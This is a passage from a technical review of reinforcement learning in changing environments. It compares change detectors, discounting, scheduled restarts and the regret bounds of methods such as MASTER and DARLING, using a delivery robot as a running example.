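| Normal (eight returns, b = 2/3) | 262 | 8.3 | 2,400 |
| Average of five returns | 674 | 21.3 | 940 |
| Average of ten returns | 1,100 | 8.3 | 2,400 |
| b = 1/2 | 142 | 44.3 | 450 |
| b = 1 | No detection | 0 | – |

As with the change in reward, PPR's delay under the normal settings was much shorter than the usual wait for a false alarm. But modest changes to those settings made PPR much slower or stopped it from working at all. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva chose the normal settings using the same three runs they report as results, so PPR's performance looks better than it would be in a new environment.

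This scenario is a good case for using more of the data. The speaker sees the new colours immediately, so an observation detector could probably detect the change within a few episodes. When the reward moved instead, the observations did not directly show the change, and the return was more informative. A detector that used both observations and returns could detect either change, although it would still have to separate changes in the environment from the effects of two agents learning at once.

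## Adapting without declaring a change

If the delivery robot's tyres wear down a little every day, no single day separates the old task from the new one. A detector will eventually raise an alarm, but the timing depends as much on its threshold as on the tyres. Cossu and colleagues accept that a detector could pick up gradual drift, but argue that this would invalidate the concept of a task, which assumes that the environment stays fixed between changes. An agent can instead adapt all the time and never declare a change, so it never abandons a working policy because of a false alarm.

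### Windows, discounting and scheduled restarts

A sliding window keeps only the last W observations. Discounting keeps all of them, but multiplies their weights by a forgetting factor λ, between 0 and 1, at every step. An observation from i steps ago then has weight λⁱ, and the weights add up to the memory length:

1 + λ + λ² + … = 1/(1 − λ)

A factor of 0.9 gives a memory length of 10 steps, as in *Adaptive Benign Overfitting (ABO)* (2026). The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) lists typical values of 0.95 to 0.99, or 20 to 100 steps. It describes a constant factor as suitable for systems that vary slowly.

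A short memory makes estimates noisy, and a long one makes them late. Suppose the robot estimates the mean of its transition errors, which have a standard deviation of 1, while that mean drifts by v per step. With a memory length of N, the estimate has

noise = 1/√(2N − 1) and lag error = v(N − 1)

The table combines the two as the square root of the sum of their squares.

| λ | Memory length | Noise | Total error, v = 0.01 | Total error, v = 0.001 |
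|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.12 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.02 | 9.99 | 1.00 |

The best memory length is about 14 for the faster drift and 64 for the slower one. *Symphony-Coord* (2026), a paper on routing work among language models, gives a similar rule for sliding windows, with the window length W proportional to (T/V)^(2/3), where V is the total change over T steps. The theoretical guarantees in *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) are also strongest when the user knows V and sets the window to match, but an agent rarely knows V in advance.

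Discounting avoids false alarms, but it makes the estimate noisier when nothing changes because the agent discards good data at every step. At λ = 0.95, the noise stays at 0.16 however long the floor remains the same, while a plain average of 10,000 errors would have a noise of 0.01.

Idle periods cause another problem. *Adaptive Control* shows that if the inputs stop carrying information, the gain (how strongly new data move the estimate) grows by a factor of 1/λ per step. After 1,000 idle steps at λ = 0.99, it is about 23,000 times larger, so the next noisy reading could throw the estimate far off. In models with far more parameters than data points, discounting may have almost no effect, because the model can fit every point whatever its weight. *Adaptive Benign Overfitting (ABO)* found nearly the same prediction errors with λ = 0.9 as with no forgetting.

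*A Sliding-Window Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes with Arbitrarily Changing Rewards* (2018) estimates transitions and rewards from the last W steps and plans with those estimates. If the environment changes within the window, the estimates can describe an environment that never existed. Suppose at least one of two lifts is working at any time, but a robot tried each lift only while that lift was broken. Its data then suggest that it can't reach the upper floor. *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2020) proves that the estimated travel time between two states can grow in proportion to W, even if every real environment in the window allows quick travel between them.

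Scheduled restarts discard all data at fixed intervals, so data from before and after a change are not mixed for long. If the robot restarts every 10,000 steps and changes come at random times, it uses outdated data for an average of 5,000 steps after each change. A restart when nothing has changed does as much harm as a false alarm that triggers the same restart. *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026), a paper on restarting after detected changes, objects to windows, discounting and scheduled restarts mainly because their settings encode prior knowledge of how the environment will change.

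### Recurrent policies and 3RL

A policy with memory can adapt without discarding anything. If the robot's first few commands each move it less than expected, a recurrent network can respond to the slipping by braking earlier at the next corner. This amounts to inferring the hidden task, but the inference stays inside the network, which raises no alarm.

*Task-Agnostic Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Caccia, Mueller and colleagues, 2022) combined this idea with replay, which means training again on stored data from earlier tasks. Its agent, 3RL, uses recurrent networks to summarize recent states, actions and rewards as z. The policy and the action values, both learned with SAC, take z as an extra input. On the nth task, old tasks would normally supply (n − 1)/n of each training batch. That share would reach 95% by the twentieth task, so in some experiments the researchers capped it at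 80% to leave room for learning the current task.

The experiments with 3RL used two sequences of simulated robot-arm tasks, one with 10 tasks of a million steps each and one with 20 tasks of 500,000 steps each. Over eight runs, 3RL had the highest average success on both, even compared with methods that received the task's identity. On the longer sequence, it matched a version of itself that trained on all the tasks at once. Giving the recurrent agent the task's identity did not improve its performance.

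However, 3RL did use the known times of task switches: it kept current and old data in separate buffers and moved data between them at each switch. Caccia and colleagues suggest that sampling recent data more often would have the same effect without knowing when tasks switch. Memory also doesn't help every algorithm. Steinparz and colleagues found that a recurrent version of PPO needed much more data than the ordinary version and tended to overfit.

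### Predicting the next task

3RL must work out the task again in each episode. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity*, Xie, Harrison and Finn (2020) instead predict the task before the episode begins. They assume that each episode i has a hidden vector zᵢ that determines its dynamics and rewards, and that zᵢ depends on the previous episode's vector. For the robot, each working day would be an episode, and z might represent tyre wear.

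Their method, LILAC, has three parts besides the policy. One network infers z from a completed episode, a second predicts next states and rewards given z, and a third, with a memory, predicts the next episode's z. For each episode, training maximises

Σₜ log p(sₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ, zᵢ) − KL[ q(zᵢ | episode i) ‖ p(zᵢ | zᵢ₋₁) ]

The first term favours vectors that help predict the data, and the second favours vectors that are predictable from the previous one. The policy receives the predicted z, so the robot could start the day already adjusted for a little more wear.

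Across three runs per setting, LILAC earned higher and steadier returns than SAC, PPO and a latent-variable method that doesn't model changes between episodes. The environments included a robot arm with a moving target and Half-Cheetah with changing wind and target speeds. SAC learned an average behaviour that suited no episode well. When the arm's target moved around a circle by 0.2 to 0.8 radians per episode, LILAC performed almost equally well at every speed tested. With a fixed target, it matched SAC.

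But a target that circles at constant speed is easy to predict. If someone polishes the floor overnight, the previous day's data can't be used to predict the change, and LILAC keeps its wrong prediction for the whole episode. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of no changes within an episode may be unrealistic, and suggest change-point methods as one way to relax it.

### Consolidating when learning is stable

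An agent can also look for periods of stability instead of changes. TFCL, from *Task-Free Continual Learning* (Aljundi, Kelchtermans and Tuytelaars, 2018), protects what a network has learned whenever its recent training losses have both a low mean and a low variance. At that point it estimates the importance Ωᵢ of each weight θᵢ from how strongly the weight affects the network's output. Later training minimises

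loss + (c/2) Σᵢ Ωᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ* is the weight's value at the last consolidation and c sets the strength of the protection. Important weights can still change, but only if the loss falls enough to justify it. The network also keeps up to 100 of its hardest examples, for training and for estimating importance.

TFCL still needs thresholds, one for the mean of the loss and one for its variance. After consolidating, it does so again only once the average loss has risen more than one standard deviation above its level at the last plateau. If that level was 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05, an average above 0.25 counts as a peak. This is a crude change detector, but a false peak does little harm because it only leads to another estimate of importance.

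Aljundi and colleagues tested the method on recognising actors in television series and on a robot that learned to avoid collisions by imitation. Neither involves learning from reward. In the SWOKS experiments, TFCL did poorly on the tasks with different rewards. The protection also has no rule for discarding knowledge that has become wrong. If the drop-off point has moved for good, the penalty still keeps the robot's network near its old weights.

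### Reactive Exploration

Steinparz and colleagues take a middle course. Their agent measures prediction errors, as a detector would, but uses them to adjust exploration continuously. It trains on the combined reward

α × observation error + β × reward error + (1 − α − β) × reward

When part of the world changes, the agent's prediction errors rise there, so it earns a bonus for going there. The bonus fades as its models learn the new task. For example, with α = 0.85 and β = 0, a green item worth 1 adds 0.15 to the combined reward. An observation error of 0.2 adds 0.17, so a poorly predicted spot is worth slightly more than an item. Once the error falls to 0.01, the bonus is less than 0.01.

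Unpredictable but harmless events, such as people crossing a lobby, could produce a permanent bonus. To limit this, a second model uses two successive observations to predict which action the agent took between them. The two models share features, so those features tend to leave out anything the agent's actions don't affect.

The main experiments changed the images every 500,000 steps, with five runs per condition. When the colours changed, ordinary PPO failed completely, then recovered as soon as the original colours returned. With the bonus, it adapted to the new colours as well. The improvement was statistically significant for both the colour change (p = 3 × 10⁻¹²) and the rotated images (p = 4 × 10⁻⁹). The improvement may well be real, but these p-values overstate the certainty because the test treated many reward averages from the same five runs as if they were independent.

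The method has no alarm threshold, but α still needs tuning. If α is too low, the agent barely explores, and if it is too high, the agent does nothing but explore. Steinparz and colleagues also set β to 0 because they knew the rewards wouldn't change in this experiment.

The DQN results are good evidence for explicit change detection. DQN learns from a large buffer of past data, and it failed after every kind of reward change. A smaller buffer helped, but too small a buffer hurt performance, and the best size depended on the interval between changes. DQN recovered from abrupt reward reversals when the experimenters shrank the buffer and restarted exploration at the moment of the change, which a reliable detector could have identified.

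Prediction errors don't always show how much exploration an agent needs. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Drift*, point out that the best policy can change a great deal without any unfamiliar states appearing, and the reverse. Their method, AES, adjusts how random the whole policy is. If ξ is the distance the best policy has moved and w is the weight on randomness, each round costs about

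C₁ξ/w + C₂w

The first term is the loss from adapting too slowly, and the second is the loss from needless randomness. The best w is √(C₁ξ/C₂), so if the drift ξ quadruples, the weight on randomness should double. The agent can't observe ξ, so AES instead uses a signal based on the errors in its value estimates.

AES reduced the performance lost to drift across 12 tasks and four patterns of change, and sped up recovery after abrupt changes. But the version with a proven guarantee averages the signal over the agent's whole life. If the signal averaged 0.01 for a million steps and then jumped to 1 for 1,000 steps, w would rise by only 5%. A lifelong agent would need a shorter average, so a memory length would again have to be chosen.

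### Tasks that return

Run and Ding recommend explicit forgetting for abrupt changes, smoothing for drift, and a memory of each task when tasks recur. If the robot's drop-off point alternates monthly between reception and the mail room, a one-week window discards the data on each task long before that task returns.

Simply continuing to train has the same effect. In *Continual Evolution Strategies in Control Tasks* (2026), a controller trained on one task after another forgot the earlier ones. Replaying a little old data preserved part of its ability, but replaying more interfered with learning later tasks. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) measured how much of a first task an agent retained after learning a second. Without replay, retention fell from 0.96 to between 0 and 0.27 in three runs. With unlimited replay and four tasks, retention stayed at 0.79 or higher on three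 tasks but fell to between 0.25 and 0.51 on the other in every run. Freezing the policy network didn't help, because its inputs, the world model's codes, kept changing.

### Same view, opposite actions

Replay can't resolve a conflict between tasks that look identical. Suppose reception is to the left of a junction and the mail room is to the right. One task gives a reward of 10 for reaching reception and 0 for reaching the mail room, and the other task swaps these rewards. If a network receives only the view of the junction as input and trains equally on data from both tasks, it learns a value of about 5 for each turn, which gives no basis for choosing between them.

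In *Same State, Different Task*, Kessler, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021) call this interference and distinguish it from forgetting. Perfect memory of both tasks doesn't remove it, since the stored data contradict each other. Their method, OWL, shares most of its network across tasks but gives each task its own output layer, or head. At test time, OWL receives no task label, so it tries the heads and increasingly uses those that earn more reward. It came close to optimal performance where replay with a single head failed, and was up to six times as successful on tasks it had never seen. During training, though, it needed a signal when each task began.

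The objection is decisive against a policy that uses only the current observation, but weaker against 3RL and LILAC, whose policies also receive a summary of past data. After one unrewarded delivery to reception, a recurrent policy can turn right at the same junction where it used to turn left. It still has to make that first delivery, because its history contains no evidence of the change until then.

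### Task-free learning in 2025 and 2026

Recent reviews treat learning without given tasks as a goal researchers have not yet reached. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* calls it a necessary path towards general AI and lists SWOKS, which detects task changes, as work in that direction. *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* says progress is limited, mainly because task transitions are hard to recognise.

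Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) list ten desirable properties for a lifelong agent in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*. The first is that the agent learns continuously in a single life, without resets or outside information about tasks. The agent may still divide its experience into tasks by itself, so this property is compatible with change detection. They know of no published evaluation that shows all ten properties in one agent. They say 3RL falls short of the first property because it uses task switches in training and relies on episodes with resets.

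They do credit PT-DQN with meeting the first property in a small experiment, in which the rewards changed on a schedule hidden from the agent. PT-DQN splits each action value into two parts:

value = permanent part + transient part

The permanent part changes slowly and stores what many situations have in common, while the transient part quickly learns corrections for current conditions. For the robot, the permanent part could store that both drop-off points are worth visiting, and the transient part could store which one gives a reward this month. No alarm is necessary, but the designer still has to choose how often the permanent part updates and how fast the transient part decays.

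## Whether acting on alarms repays its cost

An agent that restarts its learning after every alarm loses reward in different ways from one that adapts all the time. Theorists compare the two by their dynamic regret, the reward an agent loses against a policy that is optimal for each task as it comes:

dynamic regret = Σₜ (best expected reward at time t − expected reward of the agent's policy at time t)

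Every agent incurs some regret because it has to learn each new task from experience. The comparison therefore depends on how quickly regret grows with the agent's lifetime and the number of changes.

### Learning, delay and needless restarts

For an agent that restarts after alarms, most of the regret comes from three sources. The agent loses reward while it learns each new task, even if it restarts at exactly the right moment. It also loses reward between a change and the alarm, while it still follows an outdated policy. Finally, it loses reward after a false alarm, because it has to relearn what it already knew.

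Suppose the delivery robot loses a total of 10√n units of reward in its first n steps on a new task, and an outdated policy loses 0.5 units per step. The floor changes nine times at equal intervals over a million steps, which creates ten tasks of 100,000 steps each. The robot loses about 3,160 units of reward while learning each one. The table compares four ways of restarting. The detection delays are for a CUSUM on transition errors that shift by one standard deviation, and the false alarms are evenly spaced.

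| When the robot restarts | Learning | Delay | Needless restarts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the exact change points | 31,600 | 0 | 0 | 31,600 |
| After alarms, one false alarm per 10,000 steps | 31,600 | 70 | 73,300 | 105,000 |
| After alarms, one false alarm per 1,000,000 steps | 31,600 | 110 | 1,300 | 33,000 |
| Every 17,000 steps | 31,600 | 38,300 | 45,100 | 115,000 |

With the stricter threshold, the robot's total cost is only about 4% higher than with perfect knowledge of the change points, but with the looser one, alarms are hardly better than a schedule. False alarms add a lot to the total here because the robot throws away everything it has learned, while a few more steps of delay add almost nothing. Delay matters more with a slow detector such as SWOKS, which needs at least 7,400 steps to detect a change. That would add about 33,000 units of delay cost and double the total.

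The schedule in the last row is close to the best possible. If the robot restarts every W steps, over T steps it loses 10T/√W to learning, which falls as W grows, and an amount proportional to NW to delay, where N is the number of changes. The best W is proportional to (T/N)^(2/3), which makes both losses proportional to N^(1/3)T^(2/3). If the robot restarts at the change points instead, it loses only 10√((N + 1)T). If it ran a thousand times as long with the same number of changes, its loss would rise a hundredfold under the best schedule but only about 32-fold with restarts at the changes.

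Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, note that scheduled restarts, fixed windows and fixed discount factors all achieve regret of N^(1/3)T^(2/3) at best, even when N is known. The advantage of detection over these methods grows only with the sixth root of T/N, so it is modest when changes are frequent.

Gradual drift removes this advantage. If V is the total amount of change, the best possible rate under drift is V^(1/3)T^(2/3), and for some problems scheduled restarts already achieve it when the user knows V. A detector can remove the need to know V, but it can't improve the rate. If the robot's tyres wear at a constant speed forever, V and the bound both grow in proportion to T, so no method is guaranteed to stop losing reward.

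### Restarting a learner that has a guarantee

R-BOCPD-UCRL2, which Alami and colleagues published in 2023, applies this reasoning to environments with a finite number of states. It combines their restarted Bayesian detector with UCRL2, a learner that follows the best policy for the most favourable model consistent with its data. The regret bound grows with the square root of T times the number of changes, and it is worse when successive transition functions are hard to tell apart, because changes then take longer to detect.

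The previous method is tied to one learner and one detector. Wei and Luo's MASTER is designed to let any suitable learner adapt to changes without being told how often or how much the environment changes. It checks whether the learner is performing as well as its regret guarantee for an unchanging environment requires, rather than monitoring transitions.

The learner must produce an optimistic estimate of the best achievable reward, as many algorithms with regret guarantees do. MASTER then runs many copies of the learner for different lengths of time. A block of 1,024 episodes, for example, has 64 slots for copies that last 16 episodes. If the bound on average regret shrinks as 1/√t, MASTER fills each of these slots with probability 1/8. The shortest copy scheduled at any moment chooses the policy, and the longer ones pause. Short copies are meant to catch large changes quickly, and long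 ones to catch changes too small to show up in a few episodes.

MASTER restarts if either of two tests raises an alarm:

- The average reward of a completed copy exceeds the lowest optimistic estimate in the block by a wide margin, so the environment has probably improved.
- Rewards since the start of the block fall short of the optimistic estimates by more than the guarantee permits, so the environment has probably got worse.

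Wei and Luo derived a regret of order √(NT) for most of the settings they considered, which is the best possible rate for abrupt changes.

### Why MASTER's alarms don't sound

This rate leaves out constants and logarithms, and these turn out to be enormous. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, worked out what the tests require. The threshold of the second test is at least

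18 (log₂T + 1) ln(T/δ) / √T

where δ is the permitted probability of failure. For a million steps, this is 5.2 even if δ is 1, which would be no guarantee at all. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the quantity being tested can never exceed 1. For the first test, the constant is 54 instead of 18 and the threshold is 15.6.

Gerogiannis and colleagues conclude that the tests can work only if T is at least 1.24 billion steps. Strictly, that limit applies to the first test, and by the same formula the second could trigger from about 80 million steps. Both figures assume the most favourable conditions. With the guarantee that Wei and Luo use for a choice between two actions, the minimum is 143 billion steps. The regret bound is also uninformative up to about 4 × 10¹⁴ steps, because it is larger than the most reward an agent could lose.

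They confirmed this in simulations of a multi-armed bandit, a problem with no states in which the agent repeatedly chooses among several actions, or arms, with unknown average rewards. Each run had five arms and 100,000 steps, and the results are averages over 4,000 runs. The table compares the number of changes declared by MASTER and by GLRklUCB, which runs a generalised likelihood ratio test on each arm's rewards. In the "large" condition, the average rewards of some arms moved by 0.1 to 0.4. In the "small" condition, the worst arm became the best by a margin of at most 0.05.

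| Real changes | MASTER | GLRklUCB, large changes | GLRklUCB, small changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 8.3 | 1.2 |
| 101 | 0 | 69.5 | 21.5 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 136.9 | 83.8 |
| 3,163 | 0 | 98.5 | 148.4 |

MASTER performed about as well as an agent that restarted at random every 20 steps on average. GLRklUCB faced a more demanding comparison, with an agent that restarted at random but at a rate chosen with knowledge of how often changes came. For large changes, GLRklUCB had less regret in all but one setting, although it had no such knowledge. This is good evidence that well-timed restarts do more good than harm in simple problems. Detection helped even with 3,163 changes, most of which the detector clearly missed.

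The numbers are worse for full reinforcement learning problems. Gerogiannis and colleagues calculate in their 2026 paper on DARLING that MASTER needs at least 1.4 × 10¹⁹ episodes before it can raise an alarm in an environment with a finite number of states. At a million episodes per second, that would take more than 440,000 years.

Gerogiannis and colleagues also report an error in MASTER's proof. MASTER uses independent random draws to decide which slots to fill. The proof relies on the probability that a copy of the right length starts soon after a change, calculated given that the current block is still running. They object that the draws influence when a block ends, so this condition changes the draws' probabilities. They doubt the proof can be easily repaired and consider the regret bound invalid.

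This objection may be less damaging than the one about thresholds. Whether a block is still running at step t depends only on copies that started before t, and the draw for a copy starting at t is independent of them. A proof that took the draws one at a time might therefore recover much of the result, though it would not make the alarms sound any sooner.

### DARLING

Gerogiannis and colleagues' alternative, DARLING, tests rewards and transitions directly. It also keeps the data for detection separate from the data for learning. A good learner soon stops taking actions that look poor, so it would collect almost no evidence that one of them had improved. DARLING works as follows:

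1. In ordinary episodes, it runs and trains a standard learner designed for an unchanging environment.
2. At regular intervals, it inserts a probing episode, in which the agent chooses every action at random. The learner never trains on these data.
3. For each state, action and step of the episode, it stores the rewards from probing episodes as one stream of numbers.
4. For each possible next state, it stores another stream, which gets a 1 if the agent moved to that state and a 0 if it moved elsewhere.
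5. Whenever a stream gets a new value, DARLING tests whether its mean has shifted.
6. If any test raises an alarm, DARLING resets the learner at the end of the episode and erases all the streams.

With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, there are 400 reward streams and 4,000 transition streams. The test can be any that detects a shift quickly enough with few false alarms. The experiments use a generalised likelihood ratio test. When it splits a stream of n values after the first t, the two parts have means m₁ and m₂, the whole stream has mean m, and the score is

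t · kl(m₁, m) + (n − t) · kl(m₂, m)

where kl(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y)). The test raises an alarm if any split scores more than ln(n^(3/2)/δ), where δ is the intended false alarm probability for the stream.

For example, suppose a short movement has probability 0.1 on the dry floor and 0.6 on the polished one, and δ is 0.001. After 100 values from the dry floor with a mean of 0.1 and 30 from the polished floor with a mean of 0.6, the score is 15.0 and the threshold is 14.2, so the test raises an alarm. With only 25 values from the polished floor, the score would still be below the threshold.

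Since any of the 4,400 streams can cause a restart, each needs a very low false alarm probability. The proof sets this probability, δ, below 1/T, where T is the number of episodes. With a million episodes, the probability that any stream raises a false alarm before the next change is under 0.44%.

### The regret bound and the matching lower bound

Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps per episode, N the number of changes and T the number of episodes. Ignoring constants and logarithms, DARLING's regret is at most of order

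√(SAH³NT)

Gerogiannis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better than this order in every environment. Their proof divides the T episodes into N + 1 equal segments and makes one choice slightly better than the rest in each. For every algorithm, some version of this environment makes the better choice one that the algorithm rarely tries. The agent has to search again after every change, and the losses from N + 1 searches of T/(N + 1) episodes each add up to the formula above. The changes come at regular times, so knowing when they happen wouldn't help. The lower bound therefore reflects the loss from learning, and DARLING matches it because detection delay and probing add no more than the same order.

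With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, 5 changes and a million episodes, the formula gives about 447,000. The most the agent could lose is 10 million, since each step's reward is at most 1. Double-Restart Q-UCB, an earlier method that restarts on a schedule and doesn't need to know the number of changes, has a regret of order

S^(1/3)A^(1/3)H^(5/3)N^(1/3)T^(2/3) + H^(3/2)T^(3/4)

For the same example, this is about 3.7 million. MASTER's bound, if its proof could be repaired, would be √(SAH⁵NT), or about 4.5 million.

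These figures show how the bounds grow, and they aren't predictions. Probing illustrates how much the missing constants matter. If a fraction α of episodes are probing episodes and the detector needs K of them to notice a change, the delay is K/α episodes. Probing and delay together then cost at most

H(αT + NK/α)

Probing more often shortens the delay but wastes more episodes on random actions. The best probing rate is α = √(NK/T). Suppose random actions make all ten states equally likely at each step. A given stream then gets a value in one probing episode out of 40, so collecting the 30 values from the polished floor takes 1,200 probing episodes. The best α is then about 1 in 13, and the loss could reach 1.5 million, over three times the 447,000.

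DARLING can't choose α this way because it doesn't know N or K. It uses a formula instead:

α = √(kSAH) / (2√T ln²T)

where k is 1 at first and increases by 1 with each restart. In the example, this starts at about one probing episode in 19,000, or 53 in a million episodes if there are no restarts. That is far too few to collect 30 values in most streams.

The proof avoids this problem by assuming that changes are far enough apart for the detector to collect its samples and that random actions reach every state with at least some minimum probability at each step. In the example, the first assumption would require more than 200 million episodes before the first change, so the guarantee does not apply to a run of a million episodes. The proof still shows that restarting after alarms can achieve the best possible rate in the long run.

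### What the experiments support

Gerogiannis and colleagues tested DARLING on five finite-state environments and five linear ones, in which rewards and transitions depend linearly on known features. Each run lasted 50,000 episodes and had either abrupt changes at random times, up to 659 per run on average, or gradual drift. DARLING earned more reward in every scenario than its competitors, which included MASTER, scheduled restarts and, in the linear environments, a discounting method. Under drift in the finite-state environments, it also beat a scheduled method that receives prior information about the amount of change. DARLING took about 0.8 milliseconds per episode in the finite-state environments and 1.7 in the linear ones.

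It is doubtful that the alarms produced these results, which would otherwise settle the dispute in favour of detection. According to the paper, α follows the formula from the theory. In the smallest finite environment, with 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps, this gives about one probing episode in 5,200, or ten per run. With the paper's threshold, the test needs at least 14 values in a stream before it can raise an alarm, even if a reward jumps from 0 to 1, so DARLING could never have raised one there. In the linear environments, the corresponding formula gives only four probing episodes per run.

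With 659 changes per run, the changes are about 76 episodes apart on average, so most would be followed by another change before any probing episode took place. Either the experiments probed much more often than the paper specifies, or most of DARLING's advantage comes from the learner inside it. Running that learner without a detector would distinguish the two explanations, but the comparison doesn't include that test. The results include cumulative reward but not the number of alarms.

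The evidence from bandits is stronger. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same design to nine kinds of bandit problem. Its method, DAL, combines any standard bandit algorithm with a change detector and a schedule of forced actions. The forced actions need only cover the ways rewards can change. If a shop shows 5 of its 100 products at a time and observes the response to each, 20 forced rounds are enough to check them all.

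DAL outperformed every method it was compared with, including those with prior knowledge of the changes, on both simulated and real-world data. It also did well under drift, and it improved further when it learned which actions to probe instead of taking them in turn. Its guarantee, like DARLING's, requires changes to be large enough to detect and far enough apart.

Forced actions aren't always worthwhile, however. In the 2024 simulations, two detection methods without any forced exploration had even less regret than GLRklUCB, which uses it. Ordinary learning probably still tried all five arms often enough to reveal most of the changes that mattered. That is less likely in an environment with many states, where some actions are available only after a long sequence of other actions.

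### What remains unproved for deep networks

None of these guarantees covers an agent like MBCD or SWOKS. DARLING's proof assumes a learner with a known regret bound in an unchanging environment, and nobody has proved a comparable bound for algorithms such as SAC, PPO or DQN with ordinary neural networks. Without such a bound, the learning term in the decomposition is unknown, and so is the regret added by a needless restart.

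The detector is also hard to transfer. A robot that navigates by camera almost never sees the same image twice, so it can't keep a separate stream for every state. DARLING's linear version handles infinitely many states by monitoring a few informative combinations of features, but those features must be known in advance and stay fixed. A deep network's features change as it learns, so their averages can shift even when the environment hasn't changed. The proof also assumes episodes of fixed length and a finite set of actions, which don't fit a robot that runs for months without a reset and chooses its wheel speeds from a continuous range.

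In deep reinforcement learning, the evidence comes from restarts at known change points, such as Steinparz and colleagues' DQN runs and Yang's walking robot. These experiments measure the benefit of a perfect alarm, with no delay and no false alarms. Even then, the benefit depended on the size of the change. When the change was mild, Yang's robot did better in the end by keeping its old data.

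## Changes the current policy cannot reveal

Some changes leave no evidence for any detector to find while the agent follows its current policy. Suppose the delivery robot has an arm for pressing lift buttons, but all its current deliveries are on the ground floor. If the arm's shoulder motor loses most of its strength, deliveries will go as before until someone sends the robot upstairs.

Control engineers distinguish passive fault diagnosis, which uses measurements from routine operation, from active fault diagnosis, which adds test signals purely to find faults. *Robust Fault Diagnosis by Optimal Input Design for Self-sensing Systems* (2017) sets out both terms. Most of the detectors described so far are passive, and researchers disagree about whether passive detection is enough.

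### Dormant changes

In *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, Kiet and Binh call a change dormant if every trajectory has the same probability under the current policy π before and after it:

P(trajectory | old environment, π) = P(trajectory | new environment, π)

A passive detector maps a trajectory to an alarm or no alarm. If trajectories have the same distribution in the original and changed environments, so do the alarms. The detector is then no better than guessing, no matter how long it runs or how good its model is.

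A policy cannot reveal a change in the transition function if it never reaches the states and actions that the change affects. Kiet and Binh model a weak motor as one that multiplies its command by an effectiveness g. A motor with g = 0.35 produces 35% of the normal effect, but if the command is always 0, the effect is 0 with or without the fault. The likelihood ratio at every step is then 1, so a CUSUM adds ln 1 = 0 and never rises.

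The argument holds only if the motor is completely idle. If the policy sends the shoulder small commands and the fault shifts the prediction errors by 0.1 standard deviations, a CUSUM with one false alarm per 10,000 steps would still detect the fault after about 600 steps. A policy that adds random noise to every command, as SAC does during training, will therefore rarely hide a motor fault completely, though a frozen policy without noise is more likely to.

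### The price of never looking

Rewards can also change unseen. If the robot always takes the same lift, it won't learn that engineers have made another one faster. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, proved that this creates an unavoidable trade-off. Under mild conditions, if one action becomes the best for a while at an unknown time, the regret is at least

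C × T / (regret when nothing changes)

where C is a constant and T is the number of steps. A policy that does very well in an unchanging environment must therefore do badly after some change. In one of the two cases, the regret is at least of order √T. Standard UCB, a bandit algorithm that tries uncertain actions more often, has a regret of order log T when nothing changes, so its regret after the worst change is at least of order T/log T. For a million steps, and ignoring constants, that is about 72,000 instead of 1,000.

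These are worst cases. In a simulation by Garivier and Moulines, UCB quickly found an action that had improved at step 3,000 of 10,000, because it had tried that action too few times to rule it out.

*Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) shows that the trade-off doesn't depend on noise, using an example in which trying the changed action once is enough to reveal the change. The usual action always gives a reward of 0.5. Each of n other actions gives 0.5 − g, but one of them may later rise to 0.5 + g. At each step, the agent has probability p of trying one of the other actions, chosen at random. The table applies this example to a million steps with n = 4 and g = 0.1.

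| Probability of a check, p | Cost of checking if nothing changes | Average wait to find an improvement | Reward lost during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2,000 | 200 steps | 20 |
| 0.002 | 200 | 2,000 steps | 200 |
| 0.0002 | 20 | 20,000 steps | 2,000 |
| 0 | 0 | Never found | Up to 100,000 |

Zhang proves that, among policies whose loss stays within a given limit when nothing changes, the best checks of this kind keep the worst-case loss after a change within a constant factor of the lowest possible. This holds even though the agent knows exactly what sort of improvement to expect.

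An agent that knows how far rewards can move needs fewer checks. If rewards have no noise and each can move by at most B in total, an action that starts more than 2B behind the best can never overtake it. With B = 0.05, the agent could ignore any lift that starts more than 0.1 behind.

### Checking when suspicion rises

An agent can also save its checks for times when it has some reason for suspicion. The policy that earns the most reward may produce little information per step, which lengthens the detection delay. Banerjee, Liu and How therefore define a second policy, which in each state picks the action a that maximises

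Σ over s′ of T₁(s′ | s, a) · ln( T₁(s′ | s, a) / T₀(s′ | s, a) )

where T₀ and T₁ are the transition functions before and after the change. This policy detects the change quickly, but it can earn much less reward. To decide when to use it, the agent tracks

Sₙ = (1 + Sₙ₋₁) / (1 − ρ) × T₁(s′ | s, a) / T₀(s′ | s, a)

where ρ is the prior probability of a change at each step, and ρSₙ is the odds that the change has happened. The rule has a lower threshold B and an upper threshold A:

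- If S is at most B, the agent follows the best policy for the old environment.
- If S is between B and A, it follows the informative policy.
- If S exceeds A, it declares a change and switches to the best policy for the new environment.

For example, if ρ = 0.01, B = 11 and A = 900, the agent starts investigating when the probability of a change reaches about 10% and declares a change at 90%. If it finds nothing wrong, S falls below B and the agent goes back to earning reward.

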